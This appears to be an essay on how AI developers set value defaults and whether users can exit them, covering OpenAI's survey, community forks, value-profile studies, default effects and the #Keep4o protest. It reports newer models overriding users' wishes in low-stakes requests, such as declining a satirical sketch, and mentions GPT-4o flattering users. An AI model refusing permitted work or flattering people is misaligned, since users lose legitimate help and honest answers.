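OpenAI has also sought public input on its defaults. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is debatable, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, which the participants had not read. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

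The 80 percent average agreement is weaker evidence of consent than it looks. OpenAI chose the prompts, and all participants could read English. The ranking model had earlier learned from human preference data, as OpenAI acknowledged, and this may have moved its rankings closer to the participants' own. An average can also hide a dissatisfied minority. If one in ten participants agreed with the Model Spec only half the time and the rest agreed 83 percent of the time, the average would still be about 80 percent.

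OpenAI adopted some of the changes the responses suggested and deferred or rejected others. It said it was less likely to make a change the higher the affected rule was in the hierarchy. The public therefore had more influence over defaults that users can already change than over rules they cannot avoid. The argument for exit suggests the opposite priority, since people most need a say in the rules they cannot avoid. OpenAI's defense is that the highest rules guard against the worst harms, which participants had little reason to consider when comparing single answers.

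That defense explains one of the two areas where the company set aside what participants wanted. According to LLMBase, a website about AI, participants showed substantial support for letting the models write more tailored political content, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a mass scale. Participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, which the company put off until it had done more research and product development. OpenAI's own account is consistent with this. The company names targeted political persuasion as a risk that the survey could not capture, and notes that participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance.

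OpenAI recognized that no single default would satisfy people who disagree about values, and suggested that later work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different perspective or value system. A Muslim or Catholic user could then pick a ready-made default instead of writing one, which would help people who don't know what to ask for. OpenAI would still decide which traditions got a default and who spoke for them.

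### Models made for a community

Some Christian organizations already use open models retrained for them by Gloo, a Colorado company. Gloo controls the versions it makes, and the churches that use them are its customers. A denomination that dislikes an answer can complain to Gloo or stop using its models. Gloo is closer to churches than OpenAI is and has more reason to listen to them, but a church has no right to overrule it.

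In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a public national model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and published their methods. No foreign company can alter or withdraw it. Swiss citizens don't vote on its defaults, but anyone who dislikes them may copy the model and change it.

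SEA-LION is a family of models for the languages of Southeast Asia, developed by AI Singapore, a national research program. AI Singapore trained the first versions itself in 2023. It later retrained open models from larger developers, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. AI Singapore controls each version it releases, and because it has used several suppliers, it does not depend on any single one. But it can only build on the models those companies choose to publish.

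### What a fork permits and what it costs

Anyone who retrains an open-weight model can remove its original safeguards in the process and share the result. Licenses set the legal limits, which vary a good deal. Apertus and OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license. It allows commercial use and modification, and the licensor can't revoke it from people who follow its terms.

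Meta's Llama licenses are more restrictive. They require everyone to follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. The Llama 4 license withholds its multimodal models from companies based in the European Union. Google's terms for Gemma 3 let Google restrict uses that it reasonably believes break its rules. If a congregation forks a model under such terms, the original developer can't change the congregation's copy, but the congregation could lose the legal right to use it.

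Making the fork often takes relatively little computing power. *QLoRA* (Dettmers et al., 2023) showed that a single graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory could retrain a 65-billion-parameter model in about a day. The method compresses the original parameters, leaves them fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The congregation would still need good examples of the answers it wants, and people qualified to judge whether the retrained model gives those answers.

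Running the model costs money for as long as anyone uses it. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes of memory, more than many of the processors that people use to run models have. At 4 bits it needs 35 gigabytes and fits on a single processor, usually with some loss of quality. A small group can rent a machine or pay a hosting company, but it then depends on another party that can withdraw its service.

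The fork also becomes outdated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That gap hardly matters for advice about marriage, but it matters more to members who want one assistant for both moral questions and programming. To catch up, its makers have to move to a newer open model and repeat the retraining and the checks.

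European law imposes few obligations on a fork of this kind. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. Someone who modifies such a model can also become a provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold for this, which is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

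Retraining a large model on sermons and catechisms would fall far below that threshold. By a common approximation, training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model learns from. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. Retraining all its parameters on 100 million tokens of religious texts would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁹, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. A modifier who did cross the threshold would have to document only the modification.

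The AI Act is stricter about some uses. It classes systems that grade students or decide on admissions as high-risk. A religious school that repurposes a general-purpose assistant for either task can become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it has not retrained the model.

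## Are there real alternatives, and who takes them?

A congregation that can't afford to build and run a fork has to choose among the models that companies already offer. *FaithfulBench* found large differences between those models on religious dilemmas. On a wider range of moral trade-offs, the models are more alike, and users commonly want some things that none of them offers by default. Even where a suitable alternative exists, many people never take it.

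### What people want and what 23 models put first

In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI models the same ten scenarios. Each requires a choice between two of five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one scenario, a user with little in savings and no new job asks for a letter resigning immediately after a bad day at work. Writing the letter straight away counts as choosing autonomy, while first discussing savings, health insurance and the job market with the user counts as choosing helpfulness.

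The researchers kept the answers of 1,649 US adults, who saw every scenario twice with the options in a different order. They counted only the choices that stayed the same both times, and a person's profile is the share of those choices that favored each value. They then gave the same scenarios to 27 models from six developers, with 20 rewordings of each scenario, and kept the 23 models that answered most consistently.

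| Value | Participants who put it first | Models that put it first | Average regret with the 23 models | Average regret with three single-value models (safety, honesty, autonomy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 9 | 0.106 | 0 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 7 | 0.137 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0 | 0.201 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0 | 0.126 | 0.088 |
| Equity | 7.6% | 7 | 0.175 | 0.215 |

Autonomy or helpfulness is the top value for about 37 percent of participants but for none of the models. Equity is the top value for seven models and 7.6 percent of participants.

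The 37 percent figure overstates the shortage. Although no model puts helpfulness first, people who do have less regret, a measure of how badly the best available model fits a person, than people who put honesty first. The absence of helpfulness-first models is also a fragile result. In simulations that gave the models a test as short as the one people took, such models were absent in only 17 percent of runs. The shortage of autonomy is much better established. Autonomy-first models were absent in 97 percent of runs, and 60 percent of participants gave autonomy more weight than any of the 23 models did.

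Current models seem to respect autonomy more in the advice they give than in what they will do on request. A model can tell an employee that only he can decide about Friday prayer and still ask about his savings before writing his resignation letter. This difference may explain the apparent contradiction with *FaithfulBench*, where the models treated the user's own choice as the highest good.

### Measuring the mismatch

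To calculate regret, Mitic and colleagues multiply a person's weight on each value by a model's weight on the same value and add up the results. They compare the best total among the available models with what the person would get from an ideal model that puts all its weight on her top value:

regret = max(pₖ) − max over models of Σ pₖmₖ

Here pₖ is the person's weight on value k, and mₖ is the model's. For example, a woman who chose autonomy in all four scenarios that offered it, helpfulness and honesty twice each, and safety and equity once each has weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, in that order. Grok 4 is the best of the 23 models for her. It gives autonomy a weight of 0.158 and honesty 0.333, and her total with it is about 0.21. The ideal model would give her a total of 0.4, so her regret is about 0.19.

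Average regret across all participants was 0.140. It would fall 47 percent, to 0.074, with just two hypothetical models, one devoted entirely to honesty and the other to autonomy.

That comparison is slightly unfair to the real models. Each value appears in only four of the ten scenarios, so a model that chose honesty at every opportunity would get a weight of roughly 0.4 on this test, not 1. GPT-5, with 0.39 for safety, is close to that ceiling. Even a model that made the same choices as the woman in the example would give her a total of only 0.26, and so a regret of 0.14. Most of her regret with Grok 4 therefore comes from comparing it with an ideal that no model could reach on this test.

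The 47 percent also depends on assuming that welfare is linear, which implies that someone who chooses autonomy 40 percent of the time is best off with a model that always chooses it. Mitic and colleagues acknowledge this and also tried a measure on which the best model is the one whose profile is closest to the user's. On that measure, the two single-value models did 3.6 times worse than the 23 existing models, but three mixed models placed to suit the participants still did slightly better than all 23. In the best pair of mixed models, one gave autonomy a weight of 0.31, about twice the highest weight in any existing model. On both measures, then, the missing alternative is a model that gives autonomy more weight, and that finding is more reliable than the size of the improvement.

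### Individual fit, equal treatment and a short menu

A developer could offer several models with different priorities, but each would need its own safety tests, documentation and monitoring. Mitic and colleagues show that when there are only a few options, fitting individuals well conflicts with treating groups equally.

Suppose the developer can offer only three single-value models. Models for safety, honesty and autonomy give the lowest average regret, 0.032, but people who put equity first have a regret of 0.215, which is worse than they had with the 23 existing models. If the developer replaces the safety model with an equity model, the worst-off group's regret falls to 0.093 and the average rises to 0.045. No other choice of three such models does better for the worst-off group. The developer could still make the groups more equal by giving well-served users a model that suits them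 less, but that would benefit no one.

The conflict eases as more models are offered. A fourth model cuts average regret to 0.014 and the worst-off group's regret to 0.078, and with all five the conflict disappears. The conflict is therefore about the cost of offering more models, which the researchers suggest developers could reduce by sharing safety infrastructure, as aircraft makers share incident reporting.

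Until then, a menu that minimizes average regret treats minorities much as a majority vote does. The people who put equity first care about it more strongly than any other group cares about its top value, but they are few, so they get a model only when the developer can afford a fourth. Such a group may reasonably want a say in what goes on the menu, which is a form of voice.

### Competitors that move in the same direction

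Switching providers does little good if all the providers change in the same way. Mitic and colleagues compared older and newer models from six families and found that the newer models gave autonomy less weight in every family except xAI's Grok, where they gave it more.

In scenarios that the researchers class as low-stakes, the share of autonomy choices fell by an average of 22 percentage points from the oldest model in each family to the newest. In high-stakes scenarios, such as a cancer patient's decision to stop chemotherapy, the share was already low and fell by less than one point. DeepSeek's older model chose autonomy in 18 of 27 low-stakes trials and its newer one in 1 of 35. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 never chose it. Human participants chose it 54 percent of the time when stakes were low and 46 percent when they were high.

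Only two scenarios were low-stakes. In one, a writer wants help with a satirical sketch that exaggerates male stereotypes to expose double standards at work. Seventy-four percent of people wanted the assistant to write it as conceived, but the newest models did so in only 22 percent of trials. In the other, the resignation letter, 64 percent of people preferred that the assistant ask questions first, and the newest models always did. It is debatable, though, whether quitting a job with no savings is low-stakes. The evidence that newer models override what most users want in minor matters therefore comes mainly from the sketch. Still, more than a third of people wanted the letter written at once, and none of the newest six models did this by default.

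Mitic and colleagues tested the models only as their developers ship them. A user who writes "just the letter, no advice" may well get just the letter, but the study leaves it to later work to measure how much such instructions change the responses. The participants were all American, and the developers have since released newer models.

### How much less models vary than people

A much larger study by researchers at Meta, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and compared them with models. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans. The researchers had selected three of the answers to represent two opposing values and a balance between them. They focused on two dimensions from the World Values Survey, which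 run from religious and traditional values to secular ones, and from economic and physical security to self-expression.

People in every country vary widely in how secular their values are and how much they favor self-expression. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were secular and favored self-expression, and their scores covered only 41 percent of the range of people's scores. A grieving user who wants an assistant to affirm her faith will probably get a secular reply from all of them. This pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

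The models can produce the missing answers, but users who ask for alternatives get more of them than users who accept what the assistant gives them. When Zhang and colleagues drew four separate answers from a model, the set included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time on average. When they instead asked for four answers that "represent diverse values," that rose to 60 percent. Similarly, in *FaithfulBench*, one sentence about the user's religion improved the advice considerably.

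Asking a model to suit the user's group works only if the model can predict what that group wants. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on this, using 6,919 Reddit communities. Each model received a community profile, a post and about four comments, and had to pick the comment the community had preferred. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. Models did worse on communities with few subscribers, and better when they were given the community's raw conversations instead of a summary.

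Reddit votes are a rough guide to values, since people also vote for jokes, and the models tested are no longer the best. Still, the difference between large and small communities is plausible, and it affects who can leave the shared default. A Catholic parish can point an assistant to the catechism, which the model has probably seen in training. A small group whose norms exist mainly in its members' conversations would have to supply those conversations itself, and might do better with a fork than a setting. Lin and Wei retrained a small open model on data from many communities, and it predicted individuals' survey answers better than a model given only a description of the person.

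### Can competition supply what is missing?

If enough users want something that no model offers, a company should be able to profit by offering it. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) works out when this will happen even if every company has its own interests. One of its examples is an AI assistant for doctors, sponsored by a drug company that wants them to prescribe its drugs.

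In their model, companies first decide how their assistants will converse. Each user then picks the assistant that is best for her, talks to it and makes a decision. Companies care about what users decide. The main result needs a condition called weak market alignment, which has two parts. A company's interests must divide into separate parts, one for each user. And each user's interests must be approximately a weighted sum of what different companies want from her, with no negative weights:

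uᵢ ≈ Σⱼ wᵢⱼFⱼᵢ + constant, with every wᵢⱼ ≥ 0

Here uᵢ is how well user i does, and Fⱼᵢ is what company j gains from her decision. It is enough that the companies' separate biases can add up to her interests, even if no single company wants what she wants.

Suppose a doctor's interests are an equal mix of two drug makers' interests, and that honest advice would leave her 10 points better off than any assistant on the market. Since her gain is a mix of the companies' gains, at least one company must also gain if she gets honest advice. That company will offer it, and she will switch. The market can settle only when no such improvement is left. Each user then does about as well as she would with an assistant that fully shared her interests but had only the information that all the relevant companies have.

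The argument fails if each company has to treat all users alike. Collina and colleagues give an example with two companies and two users. Each company wants to inform a different user, but wants even more to keep the other uninformed. If the companies can tailor their assistants, each informs the user it wants to, so both users are informed. If each company has to give everyone the same assistant, both stay silent and neither user learns anything.

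This is a good argument for personalization, but it assumes that users know how every assistant would treat them, always choose the best one, and can switch freely. It also assumes that companies tailor their assistants as much as they like, whereas OpenAI has told its models not to infer a user's preferred viewpoint and answer from it. OpenAI has good reasons for that rule, but it blocks some of the tailoring the theorem depends on. The paper classes open-weight models as untailored because everybody downloads the same one, which leaves out groups that retrain them.

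The condition on interests may also hold less well for minorities. Collina and colleagues checked it against American opinion surveys, with demographic groups standing in for users and language models for companies. A mixture of models matched each group's opinions better than any single model, and adding models improved the match. Among political groups, very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest to match. The models did not compete for users, so the check shows only that the condition is roughly realistic, not that the market works this way.

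### Most people keep the default

Real users are much less active than the ones in the theorem. One hospital wanted staff to order a platelet count after blood transfusions, but they did so for 7 percent of patients. The figure rose to 59.4 percent when the hospital made the test the default, and fell back to 7.5 percent when it removed the default. The case comes from *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review that covers nine changes of default in hospital software. All nine had the intended effect, although some of the studies were at serious risk of bias.

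Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default shifted choices toward it by 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from half to about three-quarters. Results varied, and in two studies the default made people less likely to choose the option. Defaults influenced consumer decisions more than environmental ones. They also had more influence when people saw them as the status quo or as a recommendation, which is how a chatbot's answer about marriage could easily come across.

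Such averages are probably too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to get published. Mertens and colleagues reported an average effect of 0.43 across more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented, including defaults. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for this bias and got 0.04. For the class of nudges that includes defaults, the correction cut the average from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. They considered the evidence on that class undecided, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* points out that "no evidence for" in the paper's title does not mean "evidence against."

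Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argued that both averages are meaningless because the studies measured such different things. That seems right here, since we can learn little about chatbots from a single figure for all nudges. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* looked at defaults separately and estimated their effect at 0.58. This still suggests that defaults have an effect, but the estimate is uncertain, with a range from 0.17 to 1.00 and only 14 results behind it. The hospital case is more convincing than any of these averages because the hospital switched the default on and off, and orders changed accordingly.

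Hospital staff may not have cared much about platelet counts, but a Catholic asked to approve her father's assisted death cares a great deal. People with strong views should be more willing to change a default, but they have to notice it first. A pre-ticked box shows that there is another option, whereas a chatbot gives one answer with no sign that another user would have received a different one.

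Figures on chatbots are few and mostly concern the choice of model. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a slower model that reasons before answering had to select it. Altman reported that 7 percent of Plus subscribers and under 1 percent of free users used such a model on a given day. After GPT-5 began switching to reasoning automatically, the shares rose to 24 percent of Plus subscribers and 7 percent of free users. Usage limits changed around the same time, so the default may not explain the whole increase. Still, many people who would use a better model apparently did not look for it.

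In early 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, an older model whose fans had protested an earlier attempt to remove it. The company said only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That share still amounts to several hundred thousand people, and it understates demand because free users could no longer choose the model. Neither figure measures how many believers have told ChatGPT about their religion, which is the setting that matters most to the congregation.

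### What a user leaves behind

Even someone who notices and dislikes a default may find it hard to switch assistants. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, so a woman who has discussed her marriage with it for a year gets advice that takes her husband, children and finances into account. If she switched to a Christian chatbot, she would have to explain all of this again. Switching gets harder with use, so it is hardest for the people who rely on the assistant most.

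A user who switches assistants can take part of her history with her. ChatGPT users can export their conversations, and Anthropic offers a tool that has a user's old chatbot write out what it has stored about her, so she can paste it into Claude. European data protection law gives people a right to move the data they have provided from one service to another. According to regulators' guidance, that right does not cover what a company has inferred from the data, which may be much of what makes a personalized assistant useful.

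She can also avoid most of the drawbacks by using the Christian assistant for moral questions and ChatGPT for everything else. Unlike Tiebout's residents, who had to live in one town, people can use more than one chatbot. This works as long as she recognizes which questions are moral ones. The employee with the Friday meeting thought he was asking for help with an arrangement at work, so he would probably have asked the general assistant.

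Changing a personal setting takes even less effort, because the user keeps their history and adds only one sentence. It is also free, unlike a fork, so the obstacle for most people is a lack of knowledge.

### Who is left with the default

This knowledge is unevenly spread. In February 2026, 61 percent of American adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, but only 19 percent of those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026). People who rarely use a chatbot are less likely to know that they can change its behavior, though having used one does not make someone good at changing it. In the study by Mitic and colleagues, older participants and those less comfortable with technology gave autonomy slightly more weight. The correlations are only about 0.1, but they suggest that people who would benefit from changing the default are, if anything,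 slightly less able to do it. Pupils and employees may have no choice, because their school or company has chosen the assistant.

The first premise, that real alternatives exist, therefore holds fairly well for members of large traditions with well-known texts, provided they ask. It holds less well for small communities and for anyone who wants an assistant that defers to users by default. The second premise, that leaving is easy and people know about it, is half true, because changing a setting is easy but probably only a minority of the people who would want to change it know they can.

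The loss model shows how much this matters for the veto. When the congregation could leave at a cost of 4, a veto over the move from 5 to 3 was worth nothing. That is still correct for members who know how to leave, but for a member who doesn't, the veto is worth the full 20. If a share k of the members can leave, and there is no spillover, the veto is worth on average

20 × (1 − k)

per member. If a quarter of them can leave, it is still worth 15. If only 7 percent can, the share of Plus subscribers who were selecting a reasoning model on a given day, it is worth 18.6.

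A group opt-out, such as a religious school's, can bring k close to 1 because it doesn't depend on what each member knows. A developer could do something similar for the general public by asking new users whether they want advice from a particular tradition. If the developer only adds a setting to a menu, most of the congregation's case for a veto remains.

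## Does leaving weaken those who stay?

The members who know how to leave a default are often the ones a developer would otherwise hear from. Someone who can retrain a model can also show, with examples, where the old one goes wrong. If she leaves, the rest of her congregation keeps the default and has one fewer person who can argue against it. Hirschman built his theory of exit and voice around this kind of loss.

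### The railway that lost its critics

In the 1960s Hirschman studied Nigeria's state railways, which carried peanuts some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports. Trains should have easily beaten trucks over that distance, yet the railway kept losing freight and did not improve. Economists would normally expect competition to force managers to act. One reason it didn't was that the government covered the railway's losses, so managers had little to fear from losing customers. The other was that the shippers who minded bad service most were the first to switch to trucks, and without trucks they would have fought hardest for a better railway.

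Hirschman argued that when the quality of a firm's product falls, the customers who valued it most can be the first to leave, because they notice the decline and will pay more for something better. A price rise instead drives away people who barely wanted the product. Hirschman also applied the argument to American public schools. Schoppa (2022) summarizes his point in *Taking Voice Seriously*, writing that officials might even welcome the quiet once the complaining parents have moved their children to private schools.

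A monopoly may therefore face less pressure with a small competitor than with none. If customers have nowhere else to go, the angriest of them will organize. A small competitor takes those customers away, and the rest keep paying as before. Some governments have similarly let political opponents go into exile.

AI developers don't have to plan any of this, because a user who changes a setting to fix an answer she dislikes has one less thing to complain about.

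### Who leaves matters more than how many

In the earlier example, each member of the congregation who can't leave loses 20 units when the assistant's advice moves from 5 to 3 on the ten-point scale. Suppose a hundred members could campaign against the change, with an even chance of success and a total burden of 600 units. The campaign is worth running because its expected gain is 0.5 × 20 × 100 = 1,000 units.

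If ten ordinary members leave for a model of their own, the expected gain falls to 900 and the others still campaign. But the ten who leave may be the ones who know how to test a model and get a journalist interested. If the chance of success then drops to one in five, the expected gain is 0.2 × 20 × 90 = 360. The campaign is no longer worth its cost, and the ninety who stayed lose 20 each when the change goes ahead. These numbers are invented, but they show how much a few departures can matter.

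Ten programmers who build a chatbot can let the other ninety people in the congregation use it, whereas a shipper who bought a truck did nothing for the shippers who stayed with the railway. The ninety are worse off only if they don't switch to it, perhaps because they haven't heard of it or because a school or employer has chosen their assistant for them.

Political scientists disagree about whether easier exit helps people with little power. Schoppa discusses the theorist Mark Warren, who argues that people short of time, education and organization mostly keep quiet even when they can't leave, so they usually have little voice to lose. Warren would therefore give everyone the means to leave, for example through school vouchers. Schoppa replies that few providers depend on any one customer enough to improve when that customer goes, and that people organize when they have no way out. He borrows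 the example of a dictator considering a fivefold increase in the price of water. Nobody can stop using water, so the increase could well bring people into the streets, and even small protests would show the dictator that he had gone too far.

In Schoppa's account, leaders respond best when leaving is either very easy or impossible. Between those extremes, many people find both leaving and organizing too difficult. He bases this on earlier theories, without data on how organizations respond, and calls for experiments. Still, his account fits an opt-out setting buried in a menu fairly well, because the few people who find the setting stop complaining and the rest don't know it exists.

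*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* suggests that the effect also depends on whether a group has already organized. Leaders and members divide a total of 1 between them. If the members leave, they get a and the leaders get b, which together come to less than 1. Leaders offer an unorganized group just a, enough to keep it from leaving. An organized group bargains for half of what leaving would waste, and gets

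(1 + a − b)/2

Organizing therefore adds (1 − a − b)/2, and members do it only if it costs less than that. Suppose b is 0.3 and organizing costs 0.2. If leaving is worth 0.1 to the members, organizing adds 0.3, so they do it. If leaving becomes worth 0.4, organizing adds only 0.15, so they don't. They are no worse off, because the leaders now have to offer them 0.4 anyway. But a group that had organized earlier would now get 0.55 instead of 0.4.

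A denomination with permanent staff may therefore gain bargaining power from a good alternative, while scattered users who dislike the same default never organize. However, the model treats all members as identical, so it can't show what happens to the less able when the more able leave.

### Leaving and protesting in East Germany

For much of its history, East Germany seemed to confirm Hirschman's warning. Its government expelled some of its best-known critics to the West. After it loosened its exit rules in late 1983, tens of thousands more people left, and officials hoped this would rid them of troublemakers. At first it seemed to work, as crime fell in the places that had lost the most people. But some years later, more of the people who had stayed in those places tried to cross the border illegally.

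In 1989, by contrast, huge numbers of people fled to West Germany while demonstrations grew in Leipzig and other cities, and together they brought down the East German government. Hirschman (1993) reconsidered his theory in response, in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*. He had mostly treated leaving and protesting as alternatives, and he credited Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig, with pointing out that the events contradicted him.

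Some demonstrators chanted "We want out" and others "We're staying here." Activists whom Hirschman interviewed in Leipzig in 1992 said the second chant could mean either that people were staying although they didn't like it or that the government would not get rid of them. A Berlin newspaper reported in September 1989 that the two camps had marched separately, so they were not simply one movement.

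Departures probably helped protest in several ways. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, treats the mass flight as a focal point that showed unhappy people how many others felt the same and when to act. *We want out/We're staying put* (2021), a blog essay on Hirschman's account, adds that protest is less frightening for someone who could escape if it went badly. That is plausible, though the essay's main illustration is a passage from a novel.

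The Nigerian and German cases differ first in how much the departures hurt the people in charge. Nigeria's government kept paying for its railway, but East Germany could not run for long without its workers. The departures of 1989 were also more public than those of 1984. People had mostly left quietly in the earlier wave, but in 1989 East Germans could watch on West German television as crowds left. And enough capable critics stayed behind, some out of conviction and some because they couldn't go. If everyone with a grievance had been able to leave easily, few people might have been left to march.

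Most exits from an AI default are more like the Nigerian case. When a believer adds a sentence about her faith to her settings, the developer loses nothing and other users don't see the change. A network of church schools could have more influence by canceling its contract and publishing the answers it objected to, if someone who still used the assistant took up the complaint. Gloo's public grades for mainstream models may have a similar effect, because they give believers who keep the default something to cite.

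### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, the previous default, for most users, so they could no longer opt out of the new default by staying with the old one. People who preferred GPT-4o protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought it back as a legacy option that users could select.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between August 6 and 14. Two researchers coded all of them. About 13 percent described reliance on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 percent described an emotional attachment to it. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

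Lai then used word lists to test whether complaints about lost choice appeared alongside demands framed as rights, such as consent or a say in decisions. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 percent also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 percent of the others. Lai found no clear link between the language of rights and expressions of grief or talk of friendship.

| How the post described the loss of choice | Posts | Share using the language of rights | Share using the language of grief or friendship |
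|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only by implication | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| As an explicit loss | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As coercion, with words such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

The link looks fragile in the table. People who plainly said they had lost a choice were no more likely than the rest to talk about rights, and the jump comes from 16 of 31 posts that spoke of coercion. People who say a company forced something on them would also be expected to demand a choice, since the two complaints are close in meaning. Lai treats the statistics as associations and calls the jump suggestive, but elsewhere describes the loss of choice as a key catalyst of the protest.

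Lai attributes the protest to users having no exit. Many relied on ChatGPT for work or study. Some also saw GPT-4o as a particular companion that another company's model could not replace. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Since these users saw no point in going elsewhere, they pressured OpenAI. Lai notes that few posts described moving to another service.

This account explains well why those users protested, but the sample can't show how many others left. The posts came from only 381 accounts, nearly four posts each, on one platform over nine days. Someone who switched to Gemini on the first evening had little reason to keep posting under #Keep4o, just as customers who stopped using a railway had little reason to keep complaining to its managers.

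The episode does show that voice can work quickly against a developer with hundreds of millions of users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, so removing it affected many people at once. Their request was easy to grant because OpenAI could restore the old model for those who missed it without taking GPT-5 away from anyone. A congregation that wants a different default for everybody is asking for much more.

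### An option that lasted six months

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the protest until the end of March and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Posting peaked around the February retirement, at a higher level than in August, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Programmers could still use a fixed November 2024 version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid interface for developers, but OpenAI also withdrew the later version, the one ChatGPT users had known, from that interface.

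The legacy option may have made it easier for OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. In August, OpenAI had removed the model for people who used it by default. Restoring it as an option separated the users who cared enough to select it from the much larger number who got used to GPT-5. By early 2026, so few people still selected GPT-4o that OpenAI could expect most users not to notice its removal. On this reading, the option ended a broad protest and left a small group that the company could disappoint with little risk. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows what it would have done without the option, and it had other reasons to retire the model. It had already rolled back one GPT-4o update for flattering users too much, and it considered a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance one of GPT-5's improvements.

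OpenAI had also narrowed the option before withdrawing it. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had selected. Users could still choose GPT-4o from the menu, but another model might answer. Something similar could happen to a believer who has set an assistant to give religious counsel. Her questions about guilt, grief or a failing marriage are the kind that such a system might send to another model.

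The third premise of the argument for exit, that the way out stays open, therefore fails for any option the developer controls and has not bound itself to keep. This includes a school's exemption and one person's setting, but not a model that a group has downloaded under a lasting license.

Few of the protesters asked for that kind of protection, even though OpenAI had shown that it could withdraw an option. According to Wu, 27,560 posts made a specific demand. About 46 percent of these demands were for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42 percent were for continued access. Only 3.5 percent were for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes publishing the model's parameters. These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the posts, and Wu has not yet checked how it classified the demands against human judgment. But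 the gap between the last category and the other two is so wide that moderate errors would not close it.

Similarly, only about 2 percent of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28 percent said that nothing else was an adequate replacement. These figures support Lai's account of blocked exit, but they have the same weakness, because people who had found a replacement they liked would mostly have stopped posting.

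### Complaints that nobody can compare

The #Keep4o protesters had a big advantage because they had all lost the same model on the same day, and its name fit in a hashtag. Users of a personalized assistant may have no such event to rally around. If its advice on marriage gradually changes for some of them, each sees only her own conversations and can't easily tell whether the cause is a new policy, something the assistant remembers about her, or the way she phrased the question.

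Dobbe and colleagues draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who sees dissent as the feedback by which democracies learn that a rule needs changing. They want developers to allow for dissent in the design of AI systems. But an isolated user may never dissent, because she doesn't know that anyone else has her problem.

Suppose a change affects one user in a hundred, at random. In a parish of eighty people who all use the assistant, the chance that it affects at least two of them is

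1 − 0.99⁸⁰ − 80 × 0.01 × 0.99⁷⁹ ≈ 0.19

So four times out of five, nobody in the parish can find someone else there with the same problem. With a single default, all eighty would get the new advice, and any of them could show it to the others. A journalist could reproduce it from a new account. When the change depends on a user's history, a new account may show nothing wrong, and the developer can honestly say that it can't find the problem.

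The calculation assumes that who gets the change doesn't depend on religion. If the change affects people because they are Catholic, the whole parish may get it, and members could find out by talking after Mass. Believers without a parish would have a harder time finding out. Personalization therefore most isolates people who have no organization outside the assistant, and they are also the least likely to have a fork.

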